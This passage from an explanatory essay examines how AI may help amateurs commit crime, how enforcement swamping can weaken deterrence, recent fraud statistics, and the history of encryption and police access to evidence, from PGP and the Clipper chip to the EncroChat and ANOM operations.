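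The "almost a third" figure is an average over a particular list of questions and models, and a different list would give a different figure. Small models count in it as much as the most capable ones. People who persist after a refusal would probably get more help than the pilot got from single questions. But nobody tried to use the answers, and an accurate answer may be useless to someone who can't follow it or who lacks the money and materials to act on it. In the benchmark, "uplift" means the extra information in an answer, whereas the trials measure a person's extra success.

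### What criminals have done with AI

Real cases show what people attempt outside controlled experiments. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software fault that the maker doesn't yet know about. This one got past the second login check in a widely used administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the maker about the fault and may have stopped the attack before it began.

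Google inferred from the code that AI was involved, because it had the tidy style of a textbook and included an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini but couldn't identify it, so we don't know whether it was open or closed. The people involved were established criminals working together, so the case doesn't show an amateur gaining an expert's abilities. But AI does seem to have done more than save them time, by helping them find a subtle fault that common automated tools tend to miss.

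But the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors in using it had probably hindered them.

Most of the activity that Google saw was more ordinary, with attackers mainly using models for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known faults and check attack code, a volume of work that Google considers impractical without AI. Propagandists used AI to write articles and imitate voices, but Google found no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do. AI mostly saved time or increased the volume of work in these cases, several of which involved Gemini, a closed model. Some attackers keep using closed models by buying anonymous access or registering accounts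 in bulk to replace those that companies shut down.

Other AI companies have described clearer cases of AI replacing skill. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it online for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have made the central parts work without AI. The same report described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs, though they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. In October 2025 OpenAI reached the more reassuring conclusion that the offenders it had caught were using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new ways to attack. Both companies were describing closed models, and both have commercial reasons to care how such cases look.

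Open AI models are now good enough for every step of making child sexual abuse material. Making a realistic false image once took skill in photo editing, but offenders can now do it on their own computers with open image models, often using versions that other people have adapted for the purpose. Here AI has replaced skill as well as saving time. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, found 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of this rise, but could hardly explain all of it.

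How these cases were discovered affects which models appear in them. The companies' reports cover only their own customers, whereas investigators find abuse images directly or by searching a suspect's computer, whichever model the offender used. This difference probably helps explain why open models are prominent in this crime and nearly absent from the companies' reports. Open-model use in fraud and hacking is likely to be undercounted, because a well-written email or working code rarely shows which model produced it.

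### The obstacles that remain

An offence usually needs several things to go right, so removing one obstacle can multiply the number of successes and still leave success rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of working out the method, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 20 per cent chance of carrying out the physical work. The chance of doing all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the total becomes 3.2 per cent, which is eight times as high, but about 97 in 100 attempts still fail.

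AI helps amateurs most when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It can explain a specialist subject, write and repair code, and translate. It can also help a swindler persuade a victim by researching that person and writing a message in their language. It is harder to establish how many more victims swindlers catch this way, because companies' reports describe the attempts far better than the results.

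Obtaining physical materials remains a separate obstacle. Hong's participants had a working, fully stocked laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether a novice could set one up. An offender must buy equipment and materials from suppliers, who may ask questions or keep records. A lack of hands-on skill is a less reliable obstacle, because people can learn simple techniques in weeks and better models will give better advice, though long procedures can still fail at many steps.

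Fraudsters still need an account to receive the money. Laundering it often requires accomplices, who can cheat the fraudster or talk to the police.

The trials provide almost no evidence about whether people would have the nerve to commit a serious crime, because the participants were doing something legal. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone planning a serious crime has to persist for weeks without pay and at the risk of prison.

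These remaining obstacles protect against some crimes more than others. A biological attack requires materials and hands-on skill, while online fraud requires neither and much hacking requires only a computer. For those online offences, a willing amateur is held back mainly by the difficulty of keeping the money and the fear of getting caught.

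## Deterrence when offenders multiply and police do not

Deterrence depends on how likely offenders are to be punished, and that likelihood can fall when their number grows, even if the state keeps all its detectives and judges.

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people offend if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. In its simplest form, the rule is that a person offends if the gain exceeds the cost of punishment times its probability. Suppose a fraud would bring in £1,000, and punishment would cost the fraudster the equivalent of £10,000 in fines, lost earnings and time in prison. The fraud pays if the risk of punishment is below 10 per cent.

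Becker thought offenders differ from other people more in their costs and benefits than in their basic motives, though he did not claim that they know the odds or calculate quickly. On this view, someone who lacked the skill to commit a fraud had nothing to gain from attempting it, but now has something to gain with AI.

### Certainty and severity

Under the simple rule, a state could catch half as many offenders, double the punishment and deter just as well for less money. Becker observed that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries tended to combine harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. If harsher punishment reliably made up for a lower chance of capture, a rise in the number of offenders would be fairly easy to handle, since a state can lengthen sentences much faster than it can train detectives.

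In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from several reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have.

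The other three studies found no clear deterrent effect. One concerned longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and two concerned young people who had just become old enough for adult courts. In one of the two studies of young people, young men thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by about five percentage points, but they reported no convincing change in how much crime they committed. A small increase in the risk of jail may therefore do little to deter crime. Nagin's conclusion, however, is about arrest, which can lead people to lose their job and their family's respect whatever sentence follows.

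Police also prevent crime without arresting anyone. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, call this the sentinel role. An officer on the corner makes a robbery unlikely to succeed, which deters people from trying. The paper cites the German occupiers' arrest of the entire Danish police force during the Second World War, after which robbery and other street crimes rose sharply while fraud was less affected. Wartime occupation is an unusual setting, but the episode suggests that visible policing did little to prevent fraud long before fraud moved online.

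Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be punished. *Perceptual Deterrence*, by the psychologist Tom Tyler (2024), describes rule-breaking as a response to this perceived likelihood. If the real risk fell, many people might go on overestimating it for years, or they might quickly learn the truth from a friend who boasted of getting away with a crime.

### How offenders protect one another

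When the number of offences grows but the state's capacity to punish does not, each offender's risk of punishment falls. This is called enforcement swamping. The lower risk can lead more people to offend, which lowers the risk further.

The American crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman used a school class to illustrate the process in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a quiet class, a teacher can deal at once with a boy who throws a spitball. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so he gets away with it and the other children notice. The same teacher and children could end up with a quiet class or an unruly one, depending on chance events early in the year.

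Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out the theory in a 2009 paper, and the blog post gives a version with two people. Al and Bob must each choose between obeying a rule, which costs $10, and breaking it, which risks a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one of them. If only Al breaks the rule, he pays $15, so he would rather obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished, and the expected cost is $7.50, less than the $10 cost of obeying. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does. In Kleiman's version, Al moves first and can work out that Bob will follow him, so both break the rule.

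If Al and Bob had to choose at the same time, they could settle into either both obeying the rule or both breaking it. Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, compare ways of predicting which outcome people would reach. One is to assume that people reach the outcome they all prefer, which for Al and Bob is breaking the rule. Another is to assume that each person makes the safer choice when he has no idea what the other will do. If Al thinks Bob is equally likely to obey or not, breaking the rule costs Al $11.25 on average, so he obeys. Offenders who can talk to one another, or watch one another online, are more likely to reach the outcome they all prefer.

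Tabarrok points out in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* that swamping also congests courts and overcrowds prisons, so people who are convicted may get lighter sentences or early release. In one version of his model, this feedback makes a person's crime rise about twice as much as it would if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a state can punish 1,000 offenders a year and can never catch more than half of all offenders, however few there are. A punished offender loses twice the largest possible gain from offending. N people are able to offend and would do so if they expected to come out ahead, and their possible gains are spread evenly from zero to the largest.

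While there are no more than 2,000 offenders, each faces a 50 per cent risk. Half of a punishment worth twice the largest gain is equal to the largest gain, so nobody comes out ahead and nobody offends. Above 2,000 the state runs out of capacity, and the risk is 1,000 divided by the number of offenders, C. At a 25 per cent risk, for example, offending pays for the half of the N people whose gains are above half the maximum. In general, the share who offend is one minus twice the risk. A number of offenders can therefore last from one year to the next only if

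C = N × (1 − 2,000 / C), or C² − NC + 2,000N = 0.

This equation has a solution only if N, the number of capable people, is at least 8,000, eight times the state's capacity. With 6,000 capable people, the only lasting outcome is no crime. With 10,000, the equation has two solutions, at about 7,236 and 2,764 offenders.

The lower figure is a tipping point. Suppose a shock brings the number of offenders to 3,000, and people decide each year whether to offend based on last year's risk. The number rises to 3,333 the next year, then to 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 6,667 and 7,000, and levels off near 7,236. If the shock brings it only to 2,500, the number falls to 2,000 the next year and then to zero.

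| Capable people | State can punish each year | Stable numbers of offenders | Tipping point | Risk at the high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 | None | – |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 or 7,236 | 2,764 | 13.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 or 97,958 | 2,042 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | None | – |

In this example, spreading an ability to more people doesn't start a crime wave by itself, because 10,000 capable people who all obey the law will go on obeying it. But the state is now vulnerable to a shock it could once have absorbed, such as a year of police cuts or a new method of fraud that works until the banks catch up. With 100,000 capable people, a much smaller shock relative to the population is enough to start a crime wave, and the wave is far worse.

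If the state's own AI doubles its capacity to 2,000, the high level disappears. The number of offenders falls from 7,236 to 4,472 the next year, then to 1,056, then to none. The state could then return to its old capacity, and crime would stay at zero unless there was another shock. Tabarrok uses this logic to defend temporary crackdowns, which critics tend to dismiss as a waste. Cleaning New York subway cars a few at a time failed to stop graffiti because vandals soon painted them again, but cleaning nearly all of them within a short time had a more lasting effect. However, if AI also raises the number of capable people above 16,000, the high level comes back.

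In this arithmetic, doubling the punishment would work as well as doubling capacity. Nagin's evidence is one reason not to rely on that, and Bond and Hagerty (2009) give another in *Preventing crime waves*. They too find a low-crime and a high-crime outcome when enforcement staff are fixed in the short run. They conclude that penalties for moderate offences should stay below the maximum during a crime wave, because a person who faces the same penalty for a moderate and a severe crime has little reason to stop at the moderate one.

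### What the example leaves out

The example accounts for conscience only by excluding from N everyone who would never offend. But conscience may be less fixed than this implies, because people who see others cheating freely can come to feel foolish for being honest.

At the other extreme, a few people will offend whatever the risk, so crime never falls to the zero shown in the table. As fraud rises, banks add checks and people stop answering unknown callers. This lowers the gain from each further fraud, so the number of offenders should rise less than in the example. Governments also respond by spending more on enforcement, though Tabarrok thinks they do so slowly.

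The example also has only one kind of crime, whereas real police forces divide their time among many. A detective moved to fraud is no longer available to investigate burglaries, so a large increase in AI-assisted fraud could lower burglars' risk of being caught, even though AI does almost nothing to help them.

There is limited evidence that real places have more than one stable level of crime. Fu and Wolpin (2018), in *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime*, fitted a model of this kind to property crime in 238 American metropolitan areas in 2008. They estimated that Atlanta's crime rate would have been 15 per cent lower if the city had settled at the same kind of outcome as Philadelphia. The difference in kind of outcome explained almost none of the gap between Houston and Philadelphia. Their model allowed for several outcomes from the start, so the results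 show how much such a mechanism could explain, and are weaker evidence that it exists. A 15 per cent difference is far smaller than the jump from zero to 7,236.

### Online fraud was swamped before AI

Online fraud is the natural place to look for swamping, and reports of it are at record levels. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 453,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned fraud, with reported losses of more than $17.7 billion.

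Many victims never report, and nobody knows how many. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that the true cost in 2025 was $148.2 billion, over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The estimated total depends more on that multiplier than on any recent change in reported losses.

In England and Wales, a large household survey avoids the problem of reporting. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* estimates 4.5 million frauds against individuals in the year to June 2026, 11 per cent more than the year before. Theft, at 2.7 million incidents, did not change significantly. The longer trends differ even more. Total crime excluding fraud has fallen 78 per cent since its 1995 peak, according to Nelson (2026) in *Lawless Britain*, a commentary on the same survey.

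Banks' figures are more mixed. UK Finance, their trade body, counted 1.78 million fraud cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.07 million, but losses rose by 8 per cent to £659.5 million (BriefTea, *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*). The average loss per case therefore rose by about a quarter. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports more than 220,000 filings to the National Fraud Database in the same six months, a record for the first half of a year. That database covers only cases that organisations choose to file, so its total can rise while the banks' count falls.

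Fraud had been rising for years while theft stayed level, though one would also expect this pattern if AI were helping fraudsters. The FBI's centre received 288,000 complaints in 2015, as ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* notes, and the number had tripled by 2024. In 2025, the first year the FBI gave AI its own section, 22,364 complaints were linked to AI, about 2 per cent of the total. They involved losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reasonably calls the figure a floor, since victims often can't tell whether software wrote the message.

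The risk of punishment for fraud and cybercrime was already tiny before expert-level AI spread to individuals. In *Progress combatting fraud* (2022), the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that 4,816 fraud offences led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2022, down from 6,402 five years earlier. That is little more than one in a thousand of the roughly four million frauds a year, and not every charge ends in a conviction. Fewer than 1 per cent of police personnel worked on fraud investigations. In the United States, the think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. For comparison, American police cleared about 14 per cent of burglaries in 2011.

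At a one in a thousand risk of punishment, a penalty equivalent to £50,000 has an expected cost of £50 per fraud. Halving the risk would reduce that cost by £25, which is unlikely to change many fraudsters' decisions. AI can therefore do little to weaken the deterrence of online fraud, because it is already weak. The scarcity of skill and labour limited this fraud more than the police did.

Most fraudsters commit more than one fraud, however, so each faces a higher risk of punishment than the risk per fraud. Someone who commits 500 frauds a year, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, has about a 39 per cent chance of being punished within the year. If AI lets every fraudster commit ten times as many frauds and the police catch the same number of people, that chance stays the same while the takings may grow tenfold. If the number of fraudsters grows instead, the risk to each of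 them falls. Fraudsters in countries that won't cooperate face much less risk than the average, however many frauds they commit.

A low charge rate is also an imperfect guide to how well the law deters. Nagin, Solow and Lum argue that the share of crimes police solve is a poor measure of police performance because it leaves out crimes that people judged too risky to attempt. Perhaps many people still avoid defrauding their own employer or insurer because they would soon be suspected. Swamping the police could therefore reduce deterrence more for these crimes than for anonymous fraud from abroad.

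### Overload by lawful means

People can also overload a state without breaking any law. Courts must deal with the claims and appeals people file, and agencies must answer requests for information. Drafting these documents used to take hours or a lawyer's fee, which limited how many arrived. AI saves senders much of that time and money, but a judge or official still has to read what they send.

Cheap software could do this on a large scale even before language models. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. False names made that campaign deceptive, but AI can now produce many distinct and honest submissions just as easily.

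Some public bodies have begun to limit how much people can submit to them. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. It had seen some researchers submit more than 40 in a single round, and suspected that AI had written some of those applications. In Britain, a service called Objector began offering people AI-written objections to their neighbours' planning applications in 2025.

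The clearest count of AI use in court filings covers only mistakes. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 rulings that dealt with invented citations or other false material from AI. The count is a poor measure of how many filings people write with AI, because competent ones show no sign of it. But it does show that judges have extra work, since they have to check whether each cited case exists.

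More court filings can improve enforcement. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may now bring a good claim against a landlord or a government department, and a state that relied on people giving up was not enforcing its own laws very well. But punishing offenders also takes court time. Suppose defendants use AI to file more motions and appeals, and each prosecution takes a quarter more court time as a result. In the worked example, the capacity to punish falls from 1,000 to 800, and a high-crime level becomes possible with 6,400 capable people instead of 8,000.

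Fees, page limits and caps on filings would reduce the volume of material courts receive. They would also most burden people with little money and many genuine grievances, so a court would probably do better to limit repeat filers than to charge everyone.

### Concentrating on a few announced targets

Kleiman's answer to swamping needs no extra police. The authorities tell Al and Bob that they will punish Al if both break the rule. Al now faces a certain penalty, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too, and the authorities don't have to punish anyone.

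In the worked example, a state that can punish 1,000 people can make the risk of punishment 50 per cent for 2,000 potential offenders if it deals with them before anyone else. If it names 2,000 of the 10,000 and they stop, it can move on to the next 2,000, and reach everyone in five rounds. *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman's report to the US Justice Department, recommends concentrating enforcement in this way by offence, offender, and time and place, and warning likely offenders directly.

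The best evidence is for concentrating police by place. Nagin, Solow and Lum cite a review of 25 tests of "hot spots" policing, which puts more officers on the few streets where crime clusters. Twenty found significant reductions in crime, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring streets. Results for concentrating on people are less consistent. Kleiman points to HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii that punished each violation with a swift and certain but short jail stay. In 2016, a randomised trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found that this approach did not clearly reduce reoffending compared with ordinary probation.

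This method is hard to apply to online fraud because the police cannot warn people they haven't identified. They could still announce which type of offence they will pursue first, such as impersonating a hospital, but the threat would mean little to a fraudster abroad. The method is more promising where the authorities or a company already know the potential offenders by name. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes warning policyholders and then acting quickly against a few who ignore the warning, and it cites research in which a written reminder of the penalties changed claimants' behaviour.

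Announcing which offenders the state will pursue first can weaken deterrence for everyone lower on the list, because if the first group keeps offending, the rest know the state will be too busy to pursue them.

### Stopping the money and adding capacity

Prevention reduces the gain from crime, so it works even against offenders the state can't find. UK Finance reports that British banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the customer didn't approve, in the first half of 2026. Fraud losses totalled £659.5 million, slightly more than half of it from unauthorised fraud. On those figures, banks stopped roughly 70 per cent of attempted unauthorised fraud by value.

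Almost half of the losses came from payments that fraudsters had persuaded customers to make themselves. Banks have more trouble stopping these payments because the account holder authorises them. AI that writes convincingly is also most useful to fraudsters in this kind of scam. UK Finance wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to be stricter with the online platforms where scammers find their victims. Platforms can act before a victim has been persuaded, although banks also have an interest in shifting more of the burden to them.

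Offences can fall substantially even while attackers' tools improve. The Office for National Statistics estimates that computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses, was 54 per cent lower in the year to June 2026 than in the year to March 2017. But it rose by 23 per cent in the latest year, so defenders may be losing some of their earlier gains.

More police would also reduce crime, though by a smaller percentage than the increase in police. In Fu and Wolpin's model, 20 per cent more police in every area cut property crime by 8.2 per cent. When local governments decided how many subsidised officers to hire, the same national increase cut it by 10.6 per cent, because more of the officers went to areas where they were useful. These estimates are for thefts and burglaries by people within reach of the local police, and more police would do less to reduce fraud from abroad.

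Police could add capacity faster with AI than by recruiting, but the slowest stage of enforcement limits how many people the state can punish. If detectives can prepare 4,000 cases a year, prosecutors can handle 1,500 and the courts can hear 1,000, the state can punish at most 1,000 people a year. Software that doubled the detectives' output to 8,000 would lengthen the backlog without increasing the number punished.

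## How police get evidence: encryption and privately run models

Police get much of their evidence from records that companies keep about their customers. Telephone companies log who called whom and roughly where each phone was, email providers hold messages, and banks hold details of payments. A suspect usually can't stop these companies from handing the records over, because the court order goes to the company, which has offices and money in the country and little reason to defy a judge for one customer.

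The law generally lets police get metadata more easily than content. Content is what people said or wrote to each other, and metadata is information about a message, such as who sent it, when and from where. Some governments also make companies prepare for orders to provide such evidence. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could listen in.

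All this depends on a company holding the record and being able to read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation hold the keys that unscramble it, so the company carrying it can provide metadata but not what anyone said. When software runs entirely on a person's own computer, no company has any record of how that person uses it. Strong encryption has been freely available since 1991, and officials warned that it would leave police unable to investigate serious crime. That did not happen, and the history of encryption is the nearest thing to a test of how privately run AI might affect evidence.

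### Agreeing a secret in public

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. In 1976 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens.

Anna and Ben openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Anna secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides it by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 10. Ben secretly picks 4, works out 5⁴ = 625, divides it by 23 and sends Anna the remainder, 4. Anna then raises the number Ben sent to the power of her secret number, 4³ = 64, and Ben raises the number Anna sent to the power of his, 10⁴ = 10,000. Both results leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. Anna and Ben can now use 18 as their key, though neither sent it.

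An eavesdropper who saw 5, 23, 10 and 4 could soon find the secret numbers by trial and error. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, trial and error would take longer than the age of the universe, so the eavesdropper would need a mathematical shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists. This method and related ones, together called public-key cryptography, protect most online payments and messages. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the main ideas a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997.

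### The American attempt to control code

The United States used to classify encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and they could easily get one only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days using about 120 computers.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary email users public-key encryption. Other people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Even a conviction would not have recovered the copies already in circulation. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book. The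 export controls did not cover books, so anyone could post one abroad and scan it back into a computer.

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen. At the start of a call, each chip would send a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in a form the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check.

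In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was too weak. It used a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false blocks until one passed. Users could then keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. A longer number would have fixed this, but few customers, especially foreign ones, wanted a telephone to which the US government held the keys when they could get encryption without that feature. The administration had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

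The government's legal position was also weakening. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A district judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government rewrote the regulations before the court could rule. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the First Amendment question.

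Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. American software companies had complained for years of losing sales to foreign rivals with stronger products. The old controls never stopped a determined person from getting PGP, but they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products during the 1990s, which probably helped investigators for a while. They also did lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the export era, which attackers could exploit.

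### Orders to unlock

Once strong encryption was legal to sell everywhere, the dispute moved to how much companies must help the police. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes officials' complaint that some encryption is "warrant-proof" because, even when police have a valid warrant or wiretap order, the company holds no keys and may have no ready way to unlock the device or message.

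The best-known confrontation followed the murder of 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but too many wrong guesses at the passcode could erase the data. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this obstacle. Apple refused, arguing that it would endanger other customers' phones and that governments would keep asking for it. In March the FBI paid an outside party to get into the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether a company can be made to weaken its own product.

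British law is stronger, because ministers can serve a company with a secret notice requiring it to maintain the technical ability to provide data. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly served one on Apple concerning cloud backups encrypted so that Apple could not read them. The next month Apple stopped offering that encryption in Britain, though not elsewhere, and it challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had backed down, but by October newspapers were reporting a new notice that covered only British users. Anyone in Britain could still encrypt their own backups with another program.

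The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted chats. Member governments argued about this for three years before agreeing in November 2025 on a position that left scanning voluntary. A plan the Commission published in 2025 would also equip Europol, the EU's police agency, with better decryption tools from 2030.

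Security engineers object that intruders can also use any access built for the police. They gained a strong example in 2024, when US officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

### Did the police "go dark"?

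James Comey, then director of the FBI, popularised the phrase "going dark" in October 2014 to warn that encryption would put evidence out of investigators' reach. Apple and Google had recently announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. The longest record for testing this prediction is the US courts' annual wiretap report, which counts how often investigators encountered encryption and how often they could not get past it.

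At first, encryption did little to hinder investigators. They encountered it in 109 cases between 2000 and 2011 and got past it every time, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. State investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps in 2014 and seven in 2015, according to Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) contrasts this fall with the Obama administration's warnings about encryption, and notes that state courts authorised 21 per cent more wiretaps in 2015.

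The sceptics had read the 2015 figures correctly, but the numbers then rose steeply. The table combines state and federal taps.

| Year | Taps authorised | Taps that met encryption | Of those, taps police could not decipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | About 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The share of wiretaps on which police encountered encryption rose from 0.3 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share was probably higher, because U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lacks prosecutors' data for 329 of the authorised taps. Investigators deciphered the messages in about 12 per cent of the encrypted taps in 2024 and 7 per cent in 2025. The technical prediction was therefore broadly right, since police who encounter modern encryption on a wiretap now usually fail to decipher it.

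Police may still solve a crime when they cannot decrypt a tap. A tap counts as encrypted even if the suspect also made unencrypted calls that police could hear. Taps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3 per cent more than in 2024, although the number of taps had fallen by 24 per cent. Convictions fell by 30 per cent, to 503, but trials often come a year or more after the tap.

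The count could also understate the problem. The report leaves out locked phones and surveillance for foreign intelligence. Detectives who know that a suspect uses an encrypted app may also not bother to apply for a tap, which costs about $93,000 on average. That might help explain why the number of taps has fallen by 58 per cent since 2015, but there are other possible reasons. The Drug Enforcement Administration accounted for much of the latest drop, with its taps falling from 1,157 to 416, and it says that it had cleared an unusual backlog in 2024.

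Police could use metadata to make up for much of the content they lost to encryption. An encrypted app hides the words in a message, but phone companies still record which masts a phone used, and many apps and cars record where people have been. Police can also ask a suspect's friends for their copies of a conversation, or break into the sender's or recipient's phone, where the messages are readable. Commercial tools for extracting data from seized phones became routine police equipment during the same years that wiretaps declined.

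### Reading criminals' phones

The most productive police operations targeted companies that sold secure phones to criminals. EncroChat charged about €1,000 for a handset and €1,500 for six months' service, with round-the-clock support and remote wiping. French police began investigating in 2017 because they kept finding these phones when they raided gangs. They learned that the company used servers in France, and they eventually got access to users' messages.

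Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) counts 6,558 arrests worldwide in three years, about one for every nine of EncroChat's estimated 60,000 users. By then, investigators had collected more than 115 million conversations, authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million, and courts had imposed prison sentences totalling 7,134 years.

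Belgian investigators and their partners got into a rival service, Sky ECC, in 2021 and used more than a billion messages in investigations. Almost five years later, Belga News Agency reported in *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases* that police had identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects. Those arrested included lawyers and an employee of the Antwerp prosecutor's office. The messages also helped solve 15 murders in Albania. They showed gang leaders in countries such as the United Arab Emirates directing drug shipments remotely, but the Emirates have since extradited 13 suspects to Belgium.

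Police themselves supplied a third service, ANOM. Its developer had become an informant, and the FBI and the Australian Federal Police took over distribution of the phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Access Encrypted Devices in Major Global Crime Bust* reports, citing Europol, that ANOM grew to 12,000 devices and served more than 300 criminal groups. Wahl's *Trojan-Encrypted Device Reveals Criminal Activities* reports that police arrested 800 suspects in June 2021.

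In Australia, police read 19.37 million messages from 1,659 devices. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside third anniversary* (2024) reports that they had charged 392 people by June 2024. Courts had sentenced only 63 of them, which suggests that reading the evidence was no longer what slowed cases down. Police in South Australia arrested another 55 people after a court ruled on a legal dispute, according to TechNadu's *55 New Arrests Made in Operation Ironside in AN0M App Sting*.

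Encryption helped the police in these cases because people who trusted their phones wrote down things they might never have said on an ordinary line. The same thing happened with ordinary apps. The Australian Federal Police describe a group that shared child abuse material, mistakenly believing that an app's encryption would shield them from detection.

These successes are weaker evidence about software that has no operator, such as PGP. EncroChat and Sky ECC were companies with servers and customers, and ANOM's phones passed through a supplier the police controlled. Large free apps such as Signal do have an operator, but they have so many law-abiding users that police would struggle to justify reading everyone's messages. Offenders also learned from the arrests. The Australian Federal Police say that criminals have since spread their communications over more services. Police made 51 arrests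 when they took down another encrypted phone service in an operation coordinated by Eurojust.

### Evidence that never turned up

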